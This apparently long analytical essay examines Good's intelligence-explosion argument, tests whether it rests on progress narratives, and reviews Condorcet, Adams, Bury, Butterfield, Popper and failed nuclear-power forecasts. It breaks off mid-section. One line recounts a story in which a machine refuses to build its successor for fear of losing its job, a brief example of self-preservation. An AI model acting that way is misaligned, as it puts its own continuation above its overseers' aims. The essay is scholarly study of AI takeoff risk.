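# Progress narratives as a hidden premise in arguments about intelligence explosion

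## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the premise in question

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI). It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Takeoff, which may be fast or slow, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

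The idea is nearly as old as AI research. The British statistician I. J. Good sketched it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades it appeared mostly in science fiction and popular science, but it has since entered policy discussions. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare for one, now that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

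Critics often suspect that the argument for an intelligence explosion rests on a belief about history. On this view, people find the argument persuasive because they already think that history is a story of progress and that technology drives its own advance, and the argument would fail without that belief. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini 2025) offers a careful version of this suspicion, arguing that the deepest disagreements over AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and only secondarily about the machines. Testing whether the critics are right requires identifying the premises the argument needs.

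### Good's argument, step by step

An ultraintelligent machine, in Good's definition, is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine "could design even better machines", and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He gets through this in two sentences. Spelled out, it takes five steps:

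1. A machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual work can exist, and somebody will build it.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So the machine designs a machine better than itself.
4. The step repeats: the better machine designs a better one still, and so on.
5. The gains do not fade. They stay large enough, and come fast enough, to leave people far behind.

The first step combines two claims. In the famous passage, Good supposes that such a machine exists and asks what follows. Elsewhere in the paper, he gives his opinion that it is "more probable than not" that somebody will build one within the twentieth century. He also thought that going from human level to ultraintelligence would be cheap. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual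 method. Good answered that whoever could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

Good states the second step outright, and the third nearly follows. People designed the first machine, so a designer that far surpasses people could presumably improve on it. This inference has a small gap, because a better design has to exist and be within reach. Perfect play in noughts and crosses, for example, cannot be improved. A machine that could design a better one might also choose not to. Good noticed this second gap. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to build its successor for fear of losing its job, and replies that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment.

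The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the fourth step implicit in Good. It is implicit in the widely quoted passage, but Good states it explicitly in the introduction to the same paper: "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines".

The fifth step does not appear in the passage, and it does not follow from the fourth. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an ability scale, the second 150, the third 175 and the fourth 187.5, with each gain half the last. The machines could design successors forever without any reaching 200. Real technologies have similar feedback loops. Better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues note, but the chip industry has not exploded in the relevant sense. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because each generation of systems could do a growing share of the work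 of making the next.

The fifth step requires that the gains not fade soon, though they need not go on forever. Ord points out that growth could flatten out many orders of magnitude above where it began and still have been explosive for the part that matters. The gains also have to arrive quickly, which is why Ord gives so much weight in his equations to the time that one trip round the loop takes. Finally, the step requires specifying what the gains are in. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collects objections from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who observes that growth in intelligence may look explosive on one measure and ordinary on another.

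Good had considered the fifth step before his 1965 paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) asked whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" and called it "odds on" that it does not. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, much as firms and countries can grow too large, though he thought the evidence for this had better explanations. On the same page, an editor of the volume added a dissenting note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. So both the premise and a standard objection to it were in print by 1962. The 1965 passage keeps the word "unquestionably" from the earlier essay but omits the "odds on" estimate.

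Later writers have restored the condition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that an explosion could follow if rounds of improvement "proceed fast enough and do not quickly level off". Chan and colleagues list four frictions that might make the gains fade. One is diminishing returns, where each further unit of research effort yields less improvement than the last. The others are shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They judge that the evidence so far favours an explosion being possible, but describe that evidence as preliminary and mixed.

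### An "if" and a forecast

The core of the argument is a conditional claim about what would happen if a certain machine existed. Someone can accept it while thinking that the machine will never exist, just as an engineer can say that a valley will flood if the dam breaks without expecting the dam to break. The argument has long been worded this way. In 1959 Good began with "Once a machine is designed that is good enough". Everitt and colleagues write that *if* the pace of self-improvement increases, an explosion *may* follow. Chan and colleagues put their "what if" in the title.

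Good's forecast of when an ultraintelligent machine would be built is separate from his conditional claim that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, and the two rest on different support. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and in 1965 he changed this to the end of the century. Both dates passed without such a machine. This counts against Good as a forecaster and against the reasoning behind the dates. It doesn't count against the conditional claim, because there has not yet been a case where such a machine was built and no explosion followed.

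A belief in progress could enter the argument in two places, by making the machine seem bound to arrive or by making the gains seem bound to continue after it arrives.

### Three premises about history

A progress narrative is an account of history as a connected advance towards something higher. A family has one if it describes its past as a rise from farmhand to shopkeeper to doctor and expects the next child to rise further. Teleology means explaining events by the end they are supposed to lead to, as when someone says that rain falls so that crops can grow. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. A bank manager who justifies closing a branch by saying "everything is going online anyway" talks like a technological determinist, because this explanation leaves out the banks' own decisions.

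These are outlooks, too loose to test. An argument needs claims, and three different ones tend to travel together under the heading of progress.

The direction premise is the claim that history, evolution or technology tends towards greater intelligence or capability. Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds a fully teleological version of it. As Fisher and Severini recount, he traces a single process of increasing order from the Big Bang to the merging of human and machine intelligence, and calls the outcome humanity's "destiny".

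The self-propulsion premise is the claim that technical progress sustains itself without continued money, institutions, demand or political choice. Fisher and Severini find it in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They grant that Suleyman also discusses costs, demand and executives' incentives, which are ordinary causes that could change, but they say he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself.

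The continuation premise, which is much more modest, is that a measured past trend will continue. In a 2009 paper that Fisher and Severini discuss, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly makes his expectations conditional on current trends in technology continuing, and adds that nobody can guarantee this in advance.

People can hold any one of these without the others. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expects that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, could run for many more decades "as long as there is demand". This is continuation without self-propulsion, because the trend depends on people continuing to pay for it. A pessimist may believe that technology is out of anyone's control and leading to nothing good, which is self-propulsion without an upward direction. Someone who believes in long-run ascent can still expect Moore's law to stall next year.

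Popular statements of the argument blur the differences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes Good's conditional, then explains it by citing a trend: "The argument is this: Every year, computers surpass human abilities in new ways." Good's two sentences contain no trend, but a reader who meets the idea in this form could reasonably conclude that the whole argument rests on extrapolation.

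### Testing for a hidden premise

A hidden premise is an unstated claim without which an argument's conclusion does not follow. We can find one by denying the suspected claim, keeping everything else, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. For example, someone might say, "The bus leaves at nine, so we'll be in town by half past." If the road isn't clear, the conclusion no longer follows, so the speaker was assuming a clear road. The bus's color is not a hidden premise, because the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

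The test must be applied to one specific conclusion, because it may give different results for "an explosion would follow if the machine existed" and "an explosion is coming this century." Much of the dispute over progress comes from testing one of these conclusions and applying the result to the other.

It also matters whether someone treats past progress as evidence of future progress or as its cause. A doctor can use the last five years of a child's height measurements to make a decent guess at next year's height, but bone and hormones cause the growth, and it stops in the late teens however steady it has been. Chan and colleagues use history as the doctor does when they consult past data to estimate whether gains from AI research would outrun diminishing returns. They state openly that their projected speed-up depends on those returns holding at their past level, which is a continuation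 premise. Kurzweil comes closer to treating the past trend as the cause of further progress. The philosopher Karl Popper attacked arguments of that kind in the 1940s and 1950s, and in 1931 the historian Herbert Butterfield had already criticised the habit of telling history as a march towards the present. Their objections do not automatically apply to someone who uses past measurements only as evidence.

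So what does Good's own text rely on?

The argument does not need the direction premise. If evolution and history tend towards nothing in particular, its five steps are no stronger or weaker. Good does make one teleological remark, late in the paper, in a discussion of how brains store meaning. Metaphysically, he says, we might consider that "the function of evolution is the attainment of understanding", but nothing else in the paper depends on this. His opening claim, that human survival depends on building the machine early, is about what people need. Since people have often failed to get what they need, the claim does not imply that history tends towards building the machine.

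Good does not believe that technology propels itself in the years before the first machine, because he expects progress to depend on funding. He estimates that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubts that funders would give more than a "millikeynes", a joke unit worth about £100 million (a thousandth of one economist's estimate of John Maynard Keynes's value to the world). Even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". He hopes that by around 1980, people and computers working together will produce work impressive enough to bring in large grants.

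In the 1965 passage, Good drops this worry after the first machine. He does not mention who pays for later machines or who decides whether to switch them on. If the process cannot sustain itself, an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow, because people could stop funding the loop or forbid it. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose list of obstacles Hutter summarises, includes disasters, disinclination and active prevention among the things that could keep an explosion from happening. Hutter agrees with him that disinclination is the most likely of them, though not very likely. Good therefore does need a premise here, but a narrower one than the general doctrine. He needs only *this* loop to keep going, either because the machines can supply themselves or because people want the results badly enough to keep paying. That is compatible with believing that every railway and reactor ever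 built depended on subsidy.

Whether Good's argument needs the continuation premise depends on which conclusion is being drawn. Good cites no trend in support of the conditional, so denying that trends continue does not weaken it. His forecast for the twentieth century does rely on a trend. He expects "great advances in microminiaturization" by 1980 and writes that large computers will "surely" have reached a billion pulses per second by then. Without that expectation, his confidence in the forecast loses one of its few quantitative supports.

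Good's conditional therefore depends on an unstated premise, the fifth step, which is a claim about engineering. It concerns how much harder the next improvement is to find, compared with how much better the new designer has become. A person might believe this claim because of a progress narrative, or because of experiments or data on research productivity. The argument requires the claim to be true, regardless of why anyone believes it.

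### Why exposure is not refutation

An argument with a hidden premise is incomplete, but its conclusion may still be true. Someone may be able to show that the premise is true, it may be false, or nobody may know. Only a false premise counts against the conclusion itself, and even then another argument might support the same conclusion.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that "undersupported growth assumptions" underlie the hypothesis that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. If he is right, readers have less reason than they thought to expect an explosion, but to give them a reason to expect none, somebody would have to show that the gains do fade, and fade early. Walsh lists possible causes, from physical limits on intelligence to the difficulty of inventing better learning algorithms,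 and concludes only that an explosion is "far from inevitable".

Sceptics also rely on premises about progress. Bostrom argues in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that assuming human-level AI is impossible, or thousands of years off, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that the failure of some past predictions is no good ground for assuming it. Theodore Modis, a forecaster and Kurzweil's longest-standing critic, holds that everything under competitive pressure runs into natural limits or diminishing returns, so growth that looks exponential will turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve, which levels off. Fisher and Severini criticise this view on the same grounds as Kurzweil's, because it too fits a single curve to many different histories. Likewise, the conclusion that a particular case of growth will level off soon follows only if all growth levels off on a schedule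 that past cases reveal.

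## Progress as a law of history and its first critics, 1795–1957

The outlook that critics suspect behind Good's argument is much older than computers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, gave it its classic form in *Outlines of an historical view of the progress of the human mind* (1795). He wrote the book while hiding from arrest by the revolutionary government, and it was published the year after he died in prison. He argues that human improvement has "no other limit than the duration of the globe". Progress may speed up or slow down, he says, but it can never reverse while the earth remains habitable, and no power can now stop it. This commits him to both the direction premise and the self-propulsion premise.

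Condorcet also explained how progress could speed up: science improves teaching, and better teaching speeds up science. He points out that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematics than Newton had worked out in a lifetime. He guessed that even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one gifted person in fifty got the education to use the gift, so wider schooling would also multiply the number of scientists. This feedback loop is much like recursive self-improvement, except that each cycle takes a generation and people's innate abilities stay the same. Near the end, however, he suggests that education perhaps changes the faculties parents pass on to their children, in which case the people advancing science would also become more capable.

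Condorcet anticipated the objection from diminishing returns. As knowledge grows, people might need all their powers just to master what others already know, and discovery would stop. He answered that scientists compress knowledge by grouping scattered facts under general ones and inventing simpler notation, so the same mind can take in more. Long multiplication, for example, is much easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones. This explains how discovery could continue, but it doesn't show that compression keeps pace with the growing difficulty of new problems. An intelligence explosion would need compression to outpace that difficulty.

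Condorcet distinguished two meanings of "indefinite" when he discussed the length of human life. A quantity that increases indefinitely may approach a ceiling forever, or it may eventually pass any number anyone names. He admitted that nobody knows which description fits human improvement. Thomas Malthus replied in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that a limit may exist even if nobody can state it. Breeders can keep producing sheep with smaller heads, he argued, and nobody can say exactly where this will end, but the heads will never be as small as a rat's.

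Condorcet asked readers to give his conjectures no more certainty than the observations behind them deserved, but two of his best-known successors spoke of laws. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, taught in the 1830s that every branch of knowledge passes through three stages. People explain thunder, for example, first by a god, then by an abstract power, and finally by regularities they can observe. Comte's law has a last stage, so it is less open-ended than Condorcet's picture. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857) that stars, embryos and societies all develop from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied, because every cause has more than one effect. He called progress "a beneficent necessity", outside human control. Neither law included a rate of progress, so neither could be used to predict when a development would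 occur.

### Henry Adams supplies the numbers

The American historian Henry Adams tried to correct this. Fisher and Severini consider him an overlooked forerunner of the idea of a technological singularity, in which progress accelerates to a point beyond which human affairs can't continue as before. His work is worth studying closely because he was so open about the limits of his evidence.

Adams (1904) begins *A Law of Acceleration* with coal, saying that the power the world got from it doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of this growth came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings are a 64-fold increase in power, so on Adams's figures the tonnage grew only sixteen- to twenty-one-fold, doubling every fourteen or fifteen years. The ten-year rate thus combines increased mining with improved efficiency,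 and efficiency has a hard limit, because no engine can get more work out of coal than the energy it contains.

Adams used ocean steamers as a check. In 1905 anyone could buy a passage on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough for his purposes. The check is weak because he doesn't compare the 234 with the engine of any actual ship.

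He acknowledged that the rest was guesswork. He had no series for the temperatures that industry could reach, so he applied the ten-year rate to them "for convenience". He assumed the same rate back to 1820. For the eighteenth century he proposed a doubling every fifty years, or every twenty-five, remarking that a theorist could assume what he liked. He then applied a single slow rate to the whole period from 1400 to 1800. For the time before 1400, he claimed only that some sequence existed.

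Adams had sixty years of rough data for exponential growth, with a doubling every ten years, but the law in his title is the stronger claim that the doublings themselves come faster and faster. His only support for that claim is the contrast with earlier centuries, whose doubling times he had chosen himself. If each doubling took, say, half as long as the one before, growth would be hyperbolic, meaning that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Adams's suggestion that the force of each century is the square of the last is milder, because the total stays finite at every date even though the doublings keep getting shorter.

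Once Adams had his law, though, he treated it as a law of physics. It "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man", he wrote. He mocked the generation of John Stuart Mill for expecting growth to settle into a stationary state, and predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied the world's power a thousandfold over the twentieth century. Energy use grew roughly tenfold, and more efficient engines don't come close to making up the difference.

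### The square root of 300 years

Five years later, Adams (1909) tried a different formula in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, borrowing the idea of a phase from the physical chemist Willard Gibbs. He proposed that human thought changes abruptly, as water does from ice to liquid to steam. He thought one such change was beyond dispute, the break between medieval religion and the science of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, which he dated to 1600. He called the period before it the Religious Phase and the period after it the Mechanical Phase. The Mechanical Phase seemed to him to have ended by about 1900, because the dynamo and radium had made physics unintelligible to people who had grown up with the old mechanics.

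To predict anything he needed a rule connecting one phase to the next. He first tried gravity, plotting the movement of thought against the path of the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun at increasing speed, swung round it and flew off again. The curve didn't fit. By his reckoning the power at society's disposal had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, far faster than any comet accelerates. So he switched to electricity and a "law of squares", under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. For durations he ran the rule the other way, so that each phase lasts as many years as the square root of the phase before it:

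- The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
- The Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years.
- The Electric Phase lasts √300 years. Adams rounds this to seventeen and a half, which brings him to 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase lasts √17.5, or about four years. In 1921, thought reaches "the limit of its possibilities".

Adams then allowed that the Mechanical Phase might run for another hundred years. In that case, the Electric Phase would last √400 = 20 years, from 2000 to 2020, and the Ethereal Phase √20, or about four and a half years, which brought him to "about 2025".

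Of these inputs, only the growth of power in the nineteenth century is based on any measurement, and even the thousandfold figure comes from extending the ten-year doubling to decades before Adams's coal figures begin. The boundaries between phases are one historian's judgement. For the squares, Adams says the mathematical historian is "at liberty to assume the most convenient" starting point.

The rule has a worse problem, which is that its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. Here is the same rule with three different units:

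| Unit | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | about 2205 |

The date of 1921 depends on Adams's habit of counting in years, and nothing in history favours the year over the month. Thought reaches its limit in that year only because he also decided that the Ethereal Phase would be the last. Taking further square roots gives phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, and the sequence continues indefinitely, with the length of each phase approaching one year.

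Fisher and Severini report that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier, but this combines two separate calculations. The phrase comes from a passage in which Adams assigns successive phases the arbitrary values 6, 36 and 1,296. He squares once more for the twentieth century and gets about 1.7 million, which he treats as effectively infinite. The 2025 date comes from the other calculation, which uses square roots.

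It is hard to say how seriously Adams meant any of this. He wrote that if the formula failed to match the facts, the physicist should assign new values and try again, so no failure could have counted against the general idea. He also allowed that after the last phase, thought might stagnate indefinitely, as Mill had foreseen, or people might gain control of cosmic forces. But he certainly did not think acceleration was good. In 1904 he had imagined anarchists' bombs doubling in force and number every ten years along with everything else.

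### Bury and Butterfield on the look of direction

J. B. Bury, professor of modern history at Cambridge, was the first of these critics to study the history of the belief itself. In *The Idea of Progress* (1920), he points out that the ancient Greeks never had the idea. They knew that their ancestors had lived in caves, but most of their philosophers thought that they were living in an age of decline. In Bury's account, people have the idea of progress only when they see improvement in the past and also expect it to continue indefinitely, so the idea combines "a synthesis of the past and a prophecy of the future". His definition also includes something close to self-propulsion, because he holds that the process has to come out of human nature and not depend on any outside will, or nothing would guarantee that it continues.

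A belief can have a traceable origin and still be true, and Bury said he was not judging the doctrine's general validity. But he thought it could not be proved, and called belief in it "an act of faith". His most useful argument is that science might stop advancing. It had advanced without a halt for three or four hundred years, and people took for granted that it would continue as long as they kept working at it. Bury asked how anyone could know this. Instruments might become impossible to improve further, or the remaining problems might be too hard for the human intellect.

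Bury's objection counts heavily against Condorcet, who needed improvement to last as long as the planet. It counts less against Good, whose argument needs only enough improvement to leave people far behind, and who expects something other than a human intellect to produce it. The kind of limit Bury described could still prevent an intelligence explosion, but someone would have to show that the limit is near.

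Herbert Butterfield, another Cambridge historian, explained how a past with no direction can appear to have one. *The Whig Interpretation of History* (Butterfield, 1931) is named after the historians who sided with Protestants and Whigs (the English party of parliamentary power) and told the past as the story of how their own side's principles won. Butterfield argues that a historian who refers everything to the present can easily divide people in the past into those who helped progress and those who hindered it. This division gives the historian a rule for what to include, and the finished story leads straight to the present because the rule excludes whatever didn't lead there.

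Family trees work the same way. All of a living person's ancestors had children, but this doesn't show that everyone in the past did, because tracing ancestors leaves out anyone who had none. Butterfield's own example is Magna Carta, which looks like an early step towards modern liberty until a historian puts it back among the feudal disputes that produced it.

Condorcet admits that known peoples have sometimes advanced, sometimes sunk back into ignorance and sometimes vanished under conquest. For the long stretch before Greek writing, he therefore openly combines selected facts from different nations into "the supposed history of a single people". This composite people never declines, because Condorcet moves to another nation whenever one does. Adams does something similar for the centuries before 1400. He lists gunpowder, the compass, clocks and spectacles as they reached the West, and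 says that what the East had gained "cannot be known".

Butterfield's objection applies to Adams's choice of coal as the measure of society's progress, but not to his output figures, which count all the coal that miners dug, whether or not it contributed to later progress. Adams chose coal because his century was already proud of it. The objection doesn't apply to a trend if the person reporting it chose the measure before knowing which measures would rise, or also reports the ones that fell.

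Butterfield accepted some ideas of progress. Haughton, a historian at Cambridge, argues that readers have misunderstood him, and that he believed progress comes out of the conflict between opposing parties but rejected stories in which it has a fixed content that one party can claim. Jardine (2003) notes with some puzzlement that Butterfield also wrote in 1949 that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity".

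### Popper on trends and laws

Karl Popper criticized the logic of such predictions in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws from which its future can be predicted. His two main arguments against it have very different consequences for AI.

One of Popper's arguments concerns the difference between a law and a trend. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, such as that water at sea level boils at 100 degrees. A trend is something that went on in a particular place for a particular time. In passages reproduced by the blog Farnam Street, Popper says that the evolution of life or of a society is a single, unique process, and that watching one caterpillar, however closely, won't let anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. He thinks trends are real but last only as long as the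 conditions that produce them. The historicist's central mistake, he argues, is to believe in "absolute trends", which continue whatever the conditions.

Adams made this mistake. The growth of coal power depended on accessible seams, investors, customers and a run of improvements to the steam engine, but he treated it as a law that could not weaken. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that even a careful forecaster cannot be sure of having found all the conditions on which a trend depends, and that the longer the forecast, the more likely one of them is to change. More recently Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, has applied Popper's criticism to Kurzweil's exponential laws, though he objects only to futurists' claim that such predictions are scientific, not to making them.

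None of this forbids extrapolation. It obliges the forecaster to say what keeps the trend going and why that will last.

Popper's other argument is more ambitious. He believed that it refuted historicism on logical grounds alone. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes it from Popper's 1957 preface, and it runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
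2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper defended it by arguing that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. Anyone who could have explained in 1900 how a transistor works would already have made most of the discovery. Popper also claimed to have formally proved that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results.

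Popper's argument is convincing about the content of future knowledge, but "growth" can also mean the amount or the rate, which his argument doesn't cover. A publisher can estimate how many novels will arrive in the post next year without being able to write any of them. Similarly, someone might forecast how fast computer chips will improve, or how quickly a benchmark score will rise, without knowing which inventions will be responsible. Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed Popper's book in *Historical Laws* (1959), objected that historical conditions also shape the growth of knowledge. If so, someone who knows how much money and talent a society is putting into a problem can predict at least something about the results.

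So Popper's argument doesn't rule out forecasting a rate when the content is unknown, but it suggests when such forecasts will go wrong. The publisher's estimate is safe because no single novel changes how many people write novels. But one new method for training AI systems could alter the speed of all later AI research, and a forecaster who can't foresee the method can't foresee the change either. Forecasts of rates should therefore work better where progress comes from many small discoveries than where it depends on a few large ones.

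Popper says his refutation still allows predictions "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions", as in economics. Good's conditional claim has this form, and it doesn't require anyone to know what later machines will discover. Similarly, the programmers of a strong chess program can't foresee its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can reasonably predict that it will beat them.

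Popper, however, would have asked for tests. Economists can check their conditional claims against many past cases, but no ultraintelligent machine has ever existed. The closest evidence on Good's fifth step, the claim that the gains don't fade, is how hard it has been to find new ideas. That evidence comes from research done by people, and handing the research over to machines changes one of the conditions. Anyone who extrapolates from past research productivity, whether to predict an explosion or to predict that the gains will fade, has to explain why the old pattern would still hold after that change.

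Marcuse similarly asked who had ever held the view that Popper attacks, and an article in Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx, one of Popper's main targets, described tendencies and never claimed that they were inevitable. Anyone who states only Good's conditional could fairly make the same complaint. It doesn't defend Good's own date for the first ultraintelligent machine, because that date depended on discoveries nobody had yet made, and Good couldn't know how many were needed. A sceptic who says that such a machine is centuries away has the same difficulty, because that is also a prediction about what people will and won't discover.

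## Forecasts for nuclear power, 1945–1990

Popper demanded that forecasters explain what keeps a trend going and why it will last. Forecasters of nuclear power's growth usually did. They had working reactors, detailed estimates of fuel supply, and the breeder reactor, which could make fuel for more reactors like itself. Even so, the main official forecasts made in the 1960s and early 1970s for the year 2000 were about seven to fifteen times too high.

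### Too cheap to meter

The best-known prediction, though the least typical, came in 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted the end of famine, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. As evidence, he listed recent discoveries, "all in 15 short years". This is a progress narrative in the plainest sense, because Strauss based predictions about famine and air travel on fifteen good years in physics and biology.

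Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that by "too cheap to meter" Strauss meant power from fusion, which joins light atoms, and not fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. The AEC's fusion programme was still secret in 1954, so he couldn't have named it. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the historian Thomas Wellock finds no sign of fusion in Strauss's papers. The rest of the speech dealt with fission. Asked on the radio days later about power from "atomic piles", Strauss repeated the phrase and said the day might be close at hand. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a "very" long-range prospect.

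Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, and electricity companies immediately disowned his phrase "too cheap to meter". The president of one Cleveland utility called it a myth, since fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. That objection was available in 1954, and it is a good one, because customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires even if the fuel were free.

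### What the agencies forecast for 2000

Official forecasts had firmer grounds. In November 1962 the AEC's next chairman but one, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, sent President Kennedy the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962). Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, set out its reasoning. The AEC expected American energy use to double by 1990 and cheap fossil fuels to run out within a century. Nuclear plants might generate as much as two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, though the AEC itself called this optimistic. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in a memoir excerpted in Energy from Thorium's *1962 AEC Report to Kennedy on Nuclear Power*, recalled the matching capacity as about 700 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large reactor.)

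This argument was based on scarcity, so even someone who thought civilisation was in decline could have accepted every step of it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, did not accept all of it, and complained that the Atomic Energy Commission had failed to consider the country's energy supply as a whole.

The forecasts grew over the next decade. Goodman and Krymm collected the figures current in 1974 in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They concluded that nuclear stations would probably supply more than half the world's electricity by 2000. By 1980 the IAEA had cut its forecast range for world capacity by more than half. Data on the outcomes come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) for the United States, and from the IAEA's count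 of 438 reactors operating worldwide at the end of 2000.

| Forecaster and year | Area | Forecast for 2000 (GW) | Actual (GW) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1962 | United States | about 700 | 98 | 7 |
| AEC, 1974 | United States | 850–1,400 | 98 | 9–14 |
| AEC, 1974 | World | 2,450–3,950 | 351 | 7–11 |
| IAEA, 1974 | World | 3,600 likely, 5,300 maximum | 351 | 10–15 |
| IAEA, 1980 | World | 1,030–1,650 | 351 | 3–5 |

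Even the minimum of each forecast range was far above the outcome. Nuclear power supplied about 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2000.

World nuclear capacity grew thirteenfold between 1965 and 1975, doubling every 2.7 years. Goodman and Krymm's forecast of 3,600 gigawatts assumed that the doubling time would lengthen to nearly five years, but it extended the existing trend in electricity demand. Demand had been growing by 7 to 8 per cent a year, and forecasters had come to believe firmly that this would continue for the rest of the century. Demand grows sixfold in 25 years at 7.5 per cent a year, but only doubles at 3 per cent. The forecast was about ten times too high because the world used about a third as much electricity as it implied, and nuclear power supplied about a third of the expected share.

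Oil prices quadrupled in the crisis of 1973–74, which should have helped nuclear power. By Goodman and Krymm's figures, the savings on fuel would repay a reactor's extra building cost within three or four years. But people also responded to higher prices by using less energy. The American energy models from the early 1970s that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences compares all badly overestimated demand in 2000, because they were based on how people used energy when oil was cheap. Inflation and high interest rates meanwhile made borrowing more expensive, a heavy burden for plants that cost so much to build. Goodman and Krymm discussed the financing problem at some length but kept the forecast.

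American forecasts of nuclear capacity in 1980 became less accurate as the date approached, although Jordan reasonably warns that longer forecasts leave more time for conditions to change. The 1962 forecast was 40 gigawatts, somewhat below the actual figure of 52. The forecast rose to 95 gigawatts in 1966 and 150 in 1970, nearly three times the actual figure. Orders for reactors had boomed in the meantime. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered one from General Electric at a fixed price, on purely commercial grounds, and Holl and colleagues report that utilities ordered 75 plants within four years. The later forecasters had more evidence than their predecessors, but much of it reflected other people's optimism.

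The IAEA's projections kept falling through the 1980s, and by the end of the decade the agency had given up on extrapolation, writing in its bulletin that "the past does not portend the future" (IAEA, 1989). Some later forecasts were too pessimistic. In 2000 the International Energy Agency, a separate body, projected 323 gigawatts for 2020, which was 22 per cent too low, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. At the end of 2025 the world had 377 gigawatts in operation, still about a tenth of what the IAEA had thought most likely for 2000.

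### A reactor that makes more fuel than it burns

Breeders were central to these plans. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which can't. When an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium splits, it releases more than one neutron. One of these must split another atom to keep the reaction going. A spare neutron may enter an atom of uranium-238, which then turns into plutonium. If this happens more than once, on average, for each atom of fuel the reactor consumes, the reactor makes more fuel than it uses.

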